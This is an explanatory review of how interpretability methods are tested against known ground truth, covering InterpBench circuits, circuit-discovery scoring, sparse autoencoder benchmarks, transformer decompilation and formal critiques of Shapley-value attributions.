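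Gupta and colleagues constrain how a network responds to interventions. To build an InterpBench model, they take a network compiled by Tracr and train a new transformer alongside it. The new transformer has up to four heads per layer, while a compiled one usually has one or two. They assign each compiled head to a random head in the same layer of the new transformer, and each compiled MLP to the corresponding MLP. The remaining components are not supposed to affect the output.

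Write H for the compiled network and L for the new one. Let b be a base input with correct answer y, and s a source input. Swap(N, b, s, V) is the output of network N on b when component V has its activation from s. Training minimises a weighted combination of three losses, summed over pairs of inputs:

- Behaviour loss: Loss(y, L(b))
- Interchange intervention loss: Loss(Swap(H, b, s, V), Swap(L, b, s, V′)), where V is a component of the compiled network and V′ is its counterpart in the new one
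- Strictness loss: Loss(y, Swap(L, b, s, W)), where W is a component with no counterpart

Suppose the fraction program runs on the base input x, a, c, x, but the output of the MLP that computes is_x is replaced with its output on the source input x, x, a, a. The compiled network then takes running averages of 1, 1, 0, 0 and outputs 1, 1, 2/3, 1/2. The interchange loss trains the new network to give the same outputs under the same swap, though this is not the correct output sequence for the base input.

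The first two losses make up ordinary interchange intervention training, which has a loophole. Gupta and colleagues illustrate it with a network that should compute 3x + 2. A simple version has three components:

n₁ = 3x, n₂ = x, n₃ = −x, out = n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + 2

Suppose only n₁ has a counterpart in the program. The network's output is always correct because n₂ and n₃ cancel, and it still matches the program's after any swap of n₁. For example, with a base of x = 1 and a source of x = 4, swapping n₁ changes the output to 12 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 14, as in the program. But swapping n₂ changes the output from 5 to 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 8, although n₂ is supposedly outside the circuit. Ordinary interchange training can't detect this because it never swaps n₂. The strictness loss detects it because the output should have stayed at 5.

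The loophole also appears in practice. In networks that Gupta and colleagues trained without the strictness loss, components outside the circuit often had large effects on the output.

#### The 86 models

InterpBench contains 86 models. Sixteen are the main models that Gupta and colleagues evaluated, and another implements a simplified version of the indirect object circuit from GPT-2 small. They added the other 69 later, including 59 based on TracrBench programs.

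The 16 main models were trained until they reached 100% on two measures, interchange intervention accuracy and a strict version of it. The first is how often the new network gives the same output as the compiled one when both undergo the same swap. The second is how often the output stays the same when the swap involves a component outside the circuit. The later models score between about 99.6% and 100%.

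Many of the programs are very simple. For instance, doubling or cubing each number takes a single MLP that works as a lookup table. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses the RASP source to label the role of every component in 84 circuits of this type. The circuits have 163 components in total, about two each.

### How secure are the trained circuits?

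A score of 100% here was measured on a sample of inputs. The training sets had 20,000 to 120,000 inputs, and the validation sets were a fifth of that size, or 4,000 to 24,000. Passing 4,000 independent tests without an error is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.075%. The evidence is a little weaker than that, because training stopped when the network reached a perfect score on the validation set.

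The choice of intervention matters more. Gupta and colleagues trained the networks with interchange interventions and then tested them with other ablations. When they set components outside the circuit to zero one at a time, zeroing at least one component changed some outputs in 8 of the 16 main models. In the trained version of the fraction program, zeroing one such component changed 43% of the outputs.

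In the spam-detection model, interchange interventions on the circuit component change every output, while those on components outside the circuit change none. Zero-ablating the circuit component has no effect, but zero-ablating one of the components outside the circuit changes 10% of the outputs. A method that relied on zero ablation would therefore exclude the circuit component and include one that isn't in the circuit.

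Part of the explanation is that the strictness loss allows a component outside the circuit to add a constant. If a component always adds 5, replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero lowers the total by 5. The component carries no information about the input, so it seems reasonable to leave it out of the circuit.

Some of the outside components in the fraction model must vary, however, with the tokens or at least with the position. A component that never varies is equal to its own average, so replacing it with that average should change nothing. Replacing the outside components one at a time had never changed more than 9% of the outputs, but when Gupta and colleagues replaced all of them with their averages, essentially none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the right answer. Allowing errors of up to 0.25 raised the accuracy to 84%, but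 that is a very generous tolerance for a fraction between 0 and 1.

The classification models did better on the same test, with accuracies from 63% to 100%. Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing many activations at once can put a network into states it never normally reaches, and that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. They also acknowledge that the results may mean the circuits are "not entirely true".

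The circuits are therefore good ground truth for how these networks respond when someone swaps one component between ordinary inputs, but weaker for the claim that everything outside the circuit is irrelevant, especially in the models that output fractions.

Gupta and colleagues changed the strictness loss for the 69 later models. Training now swaps each outside component with 50% probability, and swaps all the selected ones at once. This makes it harder for spare components to compensate for one another, as they could when training swapped only one at a time.

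### Several circuits in one network

An InterpBench model performs only one task, whereas a language model uses the same components for many. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on their models because there would have been too few features to find.

The revised strictness loss came from a follow-up project that tried to address this. The researchers trained transformers to run several known circuits through the same MLP, with separate attention heads for each circuit. A token at the start of the input tells the network which task to do.

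Interchange interventions are awkward in this setting. If the base is a string of brackets and the source is a string of letters, swapping the task token can make the network apply the letter task to brackets. The researchers replaced any token that was invalid for the new task with a random valid one, so the expected output for such a swap depends partly on an arbitrary choice.

They hoped that single neurons would come to serve several tasks, as neurons in language models often do. The project ended before they could check whether this had happened or whether a sparse autoencoder could separate the tasks again.

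## How well do interpretability methods recover known mechanisms?

On small transformers with built-in circuits, the best circuit-discovery methods rank nearly every true connection above nearly every false one. But when they have to select a circuit of the right size, they typically miss about two-fifths of the true connections. Sparse autoencoders don't fully recover known features, even from artificial data that suits them. Scores also depend heavily on how researchers compute them. On similar sets of models, one method had a median score of 0 in a 2024 comparison and 0.96 in a 2026 one.

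### Scoring a ranking of edges

Most circuit-discovery methods can produce circuits of many sizes, depending on the threshold for keeping an edge, so researchers usually judge the whole ranking of edges instead of a single circuit. The edge AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose a network has five edges and the true circuit consists of A and C:

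| Edge | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the true circuit | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Method's score | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Pairing each true edge with each false edge gives six pairs. A ranks above B, D and E, while C ranks above D and E but below B. The true edge ranks higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

The full name, area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, refers to another way of getting the same number. The curve plots the share of true edges kept against the share of false edges kept as the threshold falls. Each true edge moves the curve up by 1/2 and each false edge moves it right by 1/3, so the area under it is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6. Only the order of the scores matters, so dividing them all by 1,000 doesn't change the area, as long as the thresholds go low enough to reach them.

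AUROC can make a method look better than it is when few edges are true. For example, suppose a network has 100 edges, five of them true, and a method ranks ten false edges first and the five true ones next. Each true edge outranks 85 of the 95 false ones, so the AUROC is 0.89, but a circuit made of the top five edges would contain no true edges.

### How the methods work

**ACDC** works backwards from the output, patching edges one at a time and removing those whose effect is below a threshold. It tests each edge on the network left by earlier removals, so the order of the tests can affect the result.

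**Subnetwork probing** gives each component a mask and trains the masks to preserve the output while switching off as many components as possible. An edge counts as part of the circuit if it connects two components that are in the circuit. An edgewise version masks edges instead of components.

**Edge attribution patching** (EAP) estimates the effect of every patch at once by multiplying the change in the value each edge carries by the gradient at the original input. The estimate can be badly wrong near a kink. In the maximum network, out = b + ReLU(a − b), let the original input be (3, 4) and patch the edge from a to the neuron with the value 9. The neuron's input rises from −1 to 5 and the output rises from 4 to 9, so the true effect is 5. But the neuron is off at the original input and its gradient there is 0, so EAP estimates an effect of 6 × 0 = 0.

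**EAP with integrated gradients** (EAP-IG) averages the gradient at several points between the original and altered values. In the example, the neuron is off for the first sixth of the way and on for the rest, so the average gradient is 5/6 and the estimate is 6 × 5/6 = 5, the correct value. Using only a few points would make the estimate approximate.

A single score per edge can also hide interactions between edges, as Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* Suppose a ReLU neuron's input is −1 and patching either of two edges raises it by 1. Either patch alone leaves the output at 0, but both together raise it to 1.

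### The 2024 comparison

Early comparisons of ACDC and subnetwork probing used only a few tasks, including some Tracr models, and the two methods scored about the same. Some of the answer keys were circuits that researchers had found by hand, and at least one of these, the circuit for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, was doubtful. Gupta and colleagues replaced the activations of individual components on this task. On average, replacing a component in the published circuit changed 2.8% of the outputs, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it, and some outside components had larger effects than some inside ones. These averages exclude the first MLP, which changed 99.9% of the outputs when replaced but isn't in the answer key used to test ACDC.

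Gupta and colleagues then compared five methods on the 16 main InterpBench models, whose training the last section described. That training constrained each attention head only as a whole. The answer key therefore doesn't show which of a head's inputs matter, so the scoring merges them. ACDC had the highest median AUROC, 0.959, but it scored 0.441 on at least one model, slightly worse than guessing.

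The researchers compared the methods using p-values and an effect size, which is the chance that a randomly chosen score from one method is better than a randomly chosen score from another. An effect size of 0.5 means no difference.

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Node subnetwork probing | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
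| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

The second row is significant and the fourth isn't, although the fourth has the larger effect. The paper names a test that treats the two methods' scores as separate samples, but its p-values appear to come from a paired test, which compares the methods model by model. With 16 models, the smallest possible two-sided p-value in the paired test is 2/2^16, or 0.000031, which is the value the paper gives for edgewise subnetwork probing against EAP. An unpaired test with an effect size of 0.541 would give a p-value of about 0.7.

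Pairing is appropriate because every method ran on the same models. The second row shows that ACDC tended to do better than edgewise subnetwork probing on the same model, but usually not by much. The effect size is below 0.56, the paper's minimum for a small effect, and a p-value of 0.028 is weak evidence when it is one of ten comparisons. The evidence that ACDC does better than node subnetwork probing is much stronger.

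Gupta and colleagues also conclude from the lack of a significant difference that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but sixteen models are too few to rule out a modest difference in either direction.

### A failure that probably came from the scoring

EAP had a median AUROC of 0.000. Taken literally, this means that on at least half of the models, EAP scored every false edge higher than every true one, so reversing its ranking would give a perfect score on those models.

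Gupta and colleagues found that the models had very small gradients and suggested that the cause was training them to 100% accuracy under interventions. This is plausible because, with the standard classification loss, the gradient with respect to the correct answer's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. If p is 0.9999, the gradient is −0.0001.

But small gradients alone shouldn't produce an AUROC of 0. If they shrink all the scores equally, their order stays the same, and if they turn them all into zeros, the ties give an AUROC of 0.5. More likely, the thresholds didn't go low enough. If every threshold is above every score, each one produces an empty circuit, and the curve never leaves its starting point.

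In a revised version of their paper, Tan and colleagues reran all five methods and, in one analysis, used every score as a threshold. EAP's median rose to 0.960. The rerun used 15 InterpBench models and one new model, but a single replacement can't explain such a change.

| Method | Median AUROC, 2024 | Median AUROC, 2026 rerun, all thresholds | Median share of true edges found at the true circuit size | Mean faithfulness across circuit sizes |
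|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.959 | 0.979 | 56% | 0.956 |
| EAP-IG | 0.910 | 0.975 | 58% | 0.945 |
| EAP | 0.000 | 0.960 | 59% | 0.831 |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | 0.884 | 0.855 | 47% | 0.952 |
| Node subnetwork probing | 0.852 | 0.848 | 36% | 0.861 |

In the fourth column, each method can select only as many edges as the true circuit has. Under this limit, even the methods with an AUROC above 0.95 find less than 60% of the true edges. In the median test case, only about 6% of all edges are true, so a few false edges near the top of the ranking barely affect the AUROC but make up much of the recovered circuit. This column is therefore more relevant than AUROC for readers who want to interpret a circuit and not just rank its edges.

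The last column follows the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published in 2025. MIB builds circuits of increasing size from a method's ranking, measures how much of the full model's performance each retains, and averages the results. This score is useful because it also works on language models, where nobody knows the true circuit.

Where both can be measured, though, the methods rank differently on faithfulness than on recovery of the true edges. EAP finds the largest share of true edges at the true circuit size but ranks last on faithfulness. Edgewise subnetwork probing ranks fourth on edge recovery but second on faithfulness, probably because it trains its masks to preserve the output, which is close to what the faithfulness score measures. A high faithfulness score on a language model is therefore weak evidence that a method has found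 the connections the model uses.

### Learning from other networks' circuits

The methods so far analyse each network from scratch. Tan and colleagues instead trained a graph neural network on transformers with known circuits and then applied it to new ones, a method they call Graph Circuit Learning (GCL). The graph neural network describes each edge of a transformer with a set of numbers, which it repeatedly updates using the numbers for connected edges (message passing). This gives it a way to learn about interactions like the one between the two patches above.

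In the revised paper's main comparison, GCL had a median AUROC of 0.946 on the 16 test cases. Without message passing it still reached 0.926. PGExplainer, a method that the researchers adapted from work on explaining graph neural networks, reached 0.950 without learning from any known circuits. It fits a small network to each transformer separately and looks for edges that are enough to preserve the output. EAP-IG had the highest median of all. (This comparison used a different scoring rule from the table, so the numbers aren't comparable.)

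The evidence that message passing helps is mixed. The first version of the paper, from August 2026, reported a median of 0.902 with message passing and 0.825 without it. But the researchers had picked the best of 14 configurations after seeing the test results, and selecting by cross-validation would have given 0.876. In the revised version, the gap was 0.020 in the main comparison but 0.087 with all thresholds.

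The revision may be more valuable for its findings about the benchmark. Of 84 InterpBench models compiled from programs, it excluded one because the released model was defective and 48 because their circuits duplicated those of eight others once each attention head's inputs were merged. A method's results on InterpBench's many simple models are therefore much less independent than results on the same number of distinct circuits would be.

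They also used InterpBench's training procedure to make new models from TracrBench programs. The first version had added 30 of them. For the revision, the researchers reloaded 30 candidates from their saved weights and tested them on new inputs. Twenty-one failed to reproduce their program's behaviour and another program took too long to compile, which left eight. A program's circuit can't be the ground truth for a model that doesn't compute what the program computes, so anyone who builds ground truth this way should test the saved model before using it to judge a method.

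### Recovering known features

InterpBench has too few features per model to test sparse autoencoders, so researchers test them on artificial activations generated from features they have chosen. The largest such test is *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). Its standard dataset represents 16,384 features as directions in a 768-dimensional space, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are active far more often than others. Many belong to a hierarchy, so a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and features at the same level of a branch are never active together.

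Each autoencoder has 4,096 units, which is fewer than the number of true features, because this is probably also the case for autoencoders trained on language models. Two scores measure recovery. For the first, each unit is matched to a different true feature, and the score is the average similarity between their directions. The second, F1, measures how well the samples where a unit is active overlap with those where its feature is active. Suppose a unit is active on 100 samples, its feature on 80, and both on 60. Then the feature is active on 60% of the unit's samples, the unit is active on 75% of the feature's samples, and F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75) = 0.67.

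None of the five designs recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka autoencoders, which have to reconstruct the data from the first few units alone as well as from all of them, did best on both scores, although they reconstructed the data poorly. Matching pursuit autoencoders reconstructed the data well but did poorly on both scores. They pick the best-fitting unit, subtract its contribution, and repeat the process on what remains. Because 16,384 directions can't all be at right angles in 768 dimensions, what remains at each step includes overlap between features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the method fits this overlap without learning the true features. Like the earlier synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, this is strong evidence that reconstruction is a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has found the right features.

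#### Testing the tests

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their results carry over to language models because they reproduce known patterns. For example, Matryoshka autoencoders do well and matching pursuit autoencoders do badly both in their tests and on SAEBench, the standard set of tests for autoencoders trained on language models. This argument depends on SAEBench being reliable, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found serious problems with SAEBench.

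Chanin audited SAEBench by recreating some of its tests on the synthetic data, where the true features are known. Chanin ran the tests on 35 autoencoders and checked whether those with higher scores also recovered the true features better. The comparison also included deliberately damaged autoencoders and a perfect one built from the true features.

Two of the tests failed. The first starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male. It removes the units most associated with the irrelevant attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears. When many units were removed, its scores were negatively correlated with true quality. The second test checks whether removing the units tied to one category harms the classifier for that category more than the classifiers for other categories. On a real language model, with 500 units removed, both tests gave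 worse scores the longer an autoencoder had trained.

Other tests did not reliably distinguish similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, and on several tests a different variant scored best in each of the three runs. The tests' rankings of the four variants were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for four autoencoders that differed more.

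The agreement between synthetic data and SAEBench is reasonable evidence about large differences between autoencoders, such as the one between Matryoshka and matching pursuit autoencoders, but almost no evidence about small improvements. The synthetic data are also built by adding together feature directions, so they can't show how well an autoencoder would do on a language model that represents some concepts differently.

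### Do circuit scores carry over to ordinary networks?

Gupta and colleagues tested whether their InterpBench models resemble ordinarily trained networks. For the program that computes the fraction of x's, they compared the distributions of weights in one layer, using a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical. The distance from an ordinarily trained network was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the InterpBench model. This is a weak test of realism, because shuffling the weights in a layer would destroy the mechanism without changing their distribution.

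InterpBench also reports a more relevant test, which ran ACDC at many thresholds, ablated everything ACDC rejected, and recorded how accuracy changed. Across five programs, the results for InterpBench models correlated at 0.80 with those for ordinary models, compared with 0.57 for compiled models. Models trained without the strictness loss, whose spare components often affect the output, reached 0.86. The difference between 0.80 and 0.86 is too small to show that making the circuit more certain makes the network less realistic, but this possibility would be worth testing on more models.

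Realistic weights seem to make known mechanisms harder to recover. ACDC's edge AUROC was at least as high on the Tracr-compiled version as on the InterpBench version for all but five programs. High scores on plain Tracr networks therefore tend to overstate how well a method will do even on small trained networks.

The gap between InterpBench and a real language model is probably much larger. In most InterpBench models, replacing a typical circuit component changes every output, while replacing a component outside the circuit changes almost none. In GPT-2 small, replacing a component changed an average of 2.8% of outputs if it was in the circuit and 0.9% if it was not. InterpBench models were trained in a way that makes circuit components easy to distinguish from the rest by patching. ACDC also finds components by patching, so the benchmark probably favours it. None of the InterpBench circuits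 resembles Somani's bracket circuit, which included all 144 attention heads.

#### Reading programs out of trained transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* gives good evidence that ordinary training sometimes leads to algorithms similar to those in compiled networks, at least on simple tasks. That would make compiled networks more relevant for testing interpretability methods.

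The method first rewrites a trained transformer as a program in a variant of RASP. Each path through the network becomes a separate set of instructions, and the variables describe tokens and positions instead of directions in the residual stream. The rewriting is exact if the layers that rescale activations can be replaced with linear ones. The resulting program can be very large, so the method then removes instructions that have little effect and replaces learned matrices with simple rules, such as "attend to the same token", wherever this preserves the output.

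A one-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer one became a program of 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced both to the same three steps: average the tokens into a table of frequencies, use those frequencies as scores for the answers, and output the character with the highest score. A transformer that copied strings without repeated tokens used the two-head mechanism from the first section, which finds the earlier copy of a token and outputs whatever followed it.

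The researchers trained the transformers on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program matched the transformer's predictions at every relevant position on at least 90% of inputs.

| Tasks | Models that coped with longer inputs | Models that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |
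| Formal languages | 9 of 14 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |

The paper attributes the failures in the last column to the transformers. Models that can't handle longer inputs probably rely on shortcuts that no short program can describe. This fits earlier theory, but the method also failed on five models that did handle longer inputs, which suggests that it has limits of its own. For languages of nested brackets, it worked when the maximum depth was 2, 4 or 12 but failed at 3, because the rescaling layers in that model couldn't be made linear. The task is hardly more complicated at depth 3 than at depth 12. When decompiling fails, we can't yet tell whether the transformer has no simple algorithm or the method missed it.

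The programs from the successful cases are also poor ground truth for testing other methods. An interpretability method produced them, so they aren't independent, and a program can pass while disagreeing with the transformer on up to 10% of inputs. Models trained on similar tasks can also use different algorithms. For copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, one model's program combines information about three tokens in an MLP step and another's uses only attention, so neither program can serve as ground truth for both models.

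### Does failing an easy test predict failing a hard one?

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis. They say a method that can't find accurate circuits in these small models won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso similarly argue that autoencoders are unlikely to work on language models if they fail on data that meet all their assumptions.

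This reasoning works only if the cause of the failure is also present in the harder case. That is probably true for matching pursuit autoencoders. They fail because features overlap, and language models seem to have many overlapping features. The method's poor results on SAEBench fit this prediction.

EAP is a counterexample. A researcher who judged it only by its median of 0.000 would have given up on a method that, with all thresholds included, ranks the edges of such models almost as well as ACDC. Even if small gradients did cause some of the failure, they may result from training these models to perfection, and a language model that is often unsure of the next token wouldn't have them to the same degree. Zero ablation also affects many InterpBench models in ways that don't match their answer keys, so a method that relies on it could fail there and still work elsewhere.

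It isn't always clear which model will be easier to interpret. The four-layer transformer produced a program almost 300,000 times as long as the one-layer transformer's, but both programs simplified to the same three lines. In the decompiling experiments, whether a model worked on longer inputs predicted success much better than its size did.

When a method fails on a small network, researchers should therefore look for the cause before ruling the method out. They can recompute the score with every threshold, check that the saved model still does its task, and run the method on compiled, InterpBench and ordinarily trained versions of the same program. If the method fails only on the InterpBench version, the training procedure is the likely cause. If it fails on both the compiled and InterpBench versions, and nothing peculiar to them explains the failure, there is little reason to trust the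 method on a language model.

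## Do attribution scores agree with proven facts about which inputs matter?

Attribution scores often disagree with proven facts about which inputs matter. The most widely used scores can rank an input that provably isn't needed for a prediction above inputs that are needed. Comparing scores with these proofs is the most direct way to use proof to test an explanation method, because both concern how the output depends on the inputs. Whether a disagreement makes the score wrong depends on what the score is supposed to mean.

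### Inputs that guarantee a prediction

In this field a feature is one of the network's inputs, such as a pixel or a column in a table, not a pattern in its activations. Suppose the maximum network, out = b + ReLU(a − b), takes inputs between 0 and 1, and we call the result "high" if it is at least 0.5. The result is high when a = 0.9 and b = 0.2. Fixing a at 0.9 guarantees a high result for any b, because the output is never below a, but fixing only b at 0.2 does not, because the output would be 0.2 if a were 0.

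The set {a} is an abductive explanation, a smallest set of features that guarantees the prediction when held at their current values. Formally, for a classifier f and an input v, a set S guarantees the prediction if

f(x) = f(v) for every input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S

S is an abductive explanation if removing any feature from it breaks this guarantee. A prediction can have several such explanations, possibly of different sizes. A feature is relevant if at least one of them includes it and irrelevant if none does, so b is irrelevant here.

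The matching notion for changing a prediction is a contrastive explanation, a smallest set of features that can alter the prediction if they change while the rest stay fixed. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) point out in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that the same features appear in both kinds of explanation. An irrelevant feature is therefore never needed either to keep a prediction or to change it.

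### An irrelevant feature with the highest score

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give a function of four features, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if x₄ is 1 and exactly one of x₁, x₂ and x₃ is 0. Of the 16 possible inputs, only 0111, 1011 and 1101 give an output of 1. The prediction to explain is the output of 0 on 1111.

Holding x₁, x₂ and x₃ at 1 guarantees an output of 0. If any one of them is left free, changing it to 0 while the other inputs stay at 1 changes the output to 1. Every abductive explanation must therefore include all three, so {x₁, x₂, x₃} is the only one and x₄ is irrelevant.

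The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Attribution methods treat the features as the team. Let φ(S) be the average output over all inputs that agree with the current input on the features in S. With m features, the Shapley value of feature i is

Sv(i) = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ φ(S ∪ {i}) − φ(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. In words, we reveal the features in a random order and record how much the average output changes, on average, when we reveal feature i. The SHAP tool, one of the most popular attribution methods, estimates these values.

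For x₄, the change depends only on how many of the other three features are already in S:

| Features already in S | φ(S) | φ(S) after adding x₄ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula gives each size of S the same total weight, here 1/4, so Sv(x₄) = (3/16 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 0)/4 = 11/64, or about 0.172. Shapley values always add up to the current output minus the average output, here 0 − 3/16 = −3/16. That leaves −23/64 for the other three features, which play identical roles and so get −23/192 each, or about −0.120. The irrelevant feature, x₄, therefore has the largest score in absolute value.

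Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of features from four up. In their construction, the gap widens as features are added. With ten features, the irrelevant one scores about 0.099 and each of the nine relevant ones scores about −0.012.

### How often this happens

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, on all 16 inputs each.

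| What happened on at least one input | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature had a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scored zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature had the highest score | 1.90% |

These percentages make the problem look more common than it is, because a function counts if the scores are wrong for even one of its 16 inputs. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one on 10% of individual inputs and had the highest score on 0.16%.

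Few of these functions resemble anything a classifier would learn. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) therefore also trained decision trees on six public datasets and computed exact Shapley values for the trees. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one on 3.1% to 59.4% of inputs, depending on the dataset, and on more than half of inputs for three of the six. So the problem also occurs in trained models, at least small ones with yes-or-no features.

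On the same trees, the SHAP tool ranked the features in the same order as the exact Shapley values on only 113 of 3,200 inputs. The test is strict, since one misplaced pair counts as a failure, and on 70% of inputs the tool got no more than eight pairs wrong. But SHAP is meant to estimate this ranking, so the mismatch is a failure even if one rejects relevance as a measure of importance.

### Is relevance the same as importance?

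One reply is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. In the four-feature example, learning that x₄ is 1 doubles the chance of an output of 1, from 3/16 to 3/8, and x₄'s positive score reflects this increase. Setting x₄ to 0 would by itself have guaranteed an output of 0, so the network output 0 despite x₄ being 1.

Marques-Silva and Huang reject this appeal to the sign of the score, because x₄ neither helps keep the prediction at 0 nor helps change it. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the general form of the objection by arguing that features of "paramount importance" can score zero, and that such scores would mislead people whatever they were meant to measure.

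A relevant input can have a Shapley value of zero. One example is x₁ in the function "if x₁ is 1, output x₂, otherwise output x₃", on the input 111. The abductive explanations are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}, so x₁ is relevant. Its Shapley value is zero because revealing x₁ raises the average output by 1/4 if only x₂ is known, lowers it by 1/4 if only x₃ is known, and doesn't change it otherwise. However, x₁ isn't essential here, since x₂ and x₃ guarantee the output without it.

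The critics have a stronger case when they quote what advocates of Shapley values have promised. One early paper said that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. This is true if "no influence" means that revealing the feature never changes the average output, but false if it means that the feature is irrelevant. The four-feature example therefore refutes the belief that the prediction must depend on the feature with the largest score, which is probably how many people read a ranked chart of SHAP scores. The Shapley value as a measure of average effect is not refuted by this example.

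### Scores built from proofs

A score that respects relevance can be computed from abductive explanations. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) defines a feature's formal attribution as the share of abductive explanations that include it, so an irrelevant feature always gets 0.

Another option is to keep Shapley's formula and change φ. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the known flaws solely to the choice of φ. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), Letoffe, Huang and Marques-Silva propose replacements that avoid all the known bad cases. One simple such replacement sets φ(S) to 1 if S guarantees the prediction and to 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature then scores 0 because adding it to a set that doesn't guarantee the prediction never produces one that does. In the four-feature example, x₁, x₂ and x₃ each get 1/3 and x₄ gets 0.

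For the if-then-else function on the input 111, the three scores are:

| Feature | Ordinary Shapley value | Formal attribution | Shapley value with the new φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| x₂ | 3/8 | 1 | 2/3 |
| x₃ | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The two scores based on proofs pick out the same features as relevant and, in this example, rank them in the same order. But one score makes x₂ twice as important as x₁, and the other makes it four times as important. No proof can settle which ratio is right, because both follow from the same set of abductive explanations.

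The repaired Shapley values weaken the original criticism, since they show that Shapley's formula didn't cause the problem. They also agree with relevance by construction, so testing them against relevance would reveal only errors in computing them. They are slow to compute exactly, because each value of the new φ requires a proof, whereas each value of the old one required an average that sampling can estimate. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* also describes a version that modifies the existing software. It reports that the changes add negligible computation but remove only some of the known limitations.

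#### Measured disagreement with LIME and SHAP

Yu and colleagues compared formal attribution with SHAP and LIME. LIME fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs on random variations of an input and uses the linear model's weights as scores. Most of the classifiers were boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and none was a neural network. The table gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

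| Data | LIME against formal attribution | SHAP against formal attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 11 tabular datasets | −0.36 to 0.22 | −0.39 to 0.27 |
| Digits and chest X-rays, 10 × 10 pixels | −0.33 to −0.02 | 0.24 to 0.48 |
| Two sets of software changes, scored for risk of defects | −0.08 to 0.05 | −0.13 to 0.00 |

On the tabular data, LIME's and SHAP's feature rankings were almost unrelated to the formal ranking. Their scores also differed from the formal scores. With scores rescaled to between 0 and 1, the differences summed over all features averaged between 1.39 and 5.13 for LIME and between 1.40 and 4.76 for SHAP, on datasets with roughly 7 to 15 features.

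For full-size images of 28 × 28 pixels, listing every abductive explanation took too long, so the comparison used the explanations found in two hours. SHAP's correlations were between 0.24 and 0.42, and LIME's were between −0.80 and −0.66. Yu and colleagues also found that a ten-second search came closer to the reference ranking than either method. This is useful for anyone who wants formal attributions quickly, but it isn't evidence that formal attributions are the right measure, because a short search should be expected to approximate the result of a longer one.

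The low correlations are weaker evidence against LIME and SHAP than the four-feature example is. The list of abductive explanations is proven, but the ranking also depends on a decision to count them all equally, so a feature gains as much from an explanation with ten features as from one with two. Yu and colleagues got almost identical results when they weighted explanations by size. Irrelevant features, which appear in no abductive explanation, provide a cleaner test. In one small model that predicts income, the only two abductive explanations were education combined with working hours, and education combined with marital status. LIME and SHAP both gave a non-zero score to the person's relationship to the household, which is irrelevant, and both failed to rank education highest.

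### Inputs that never occur

Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that a guarantee has to cover every combination of feature values, including ones that never appear in practice. This makes abductive explanations longer than they need to be, and it can change whether a feature counts as relevant. In the four-feature example, if x₁ were never 0 in real data, x₂ and x₃ alone would guarantee the prediction, and x₁ would be irrelevant.

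The objection doesn't justify the score of x₄. Every input with an output of 1 has x₄ = 1, so holding x₄ at 1 rules out none of them and can't help guarantee an output of 0, whichever inputs we exclude. Shapley values also depend on which inputs we include, and the calculations above count all 16 equally.

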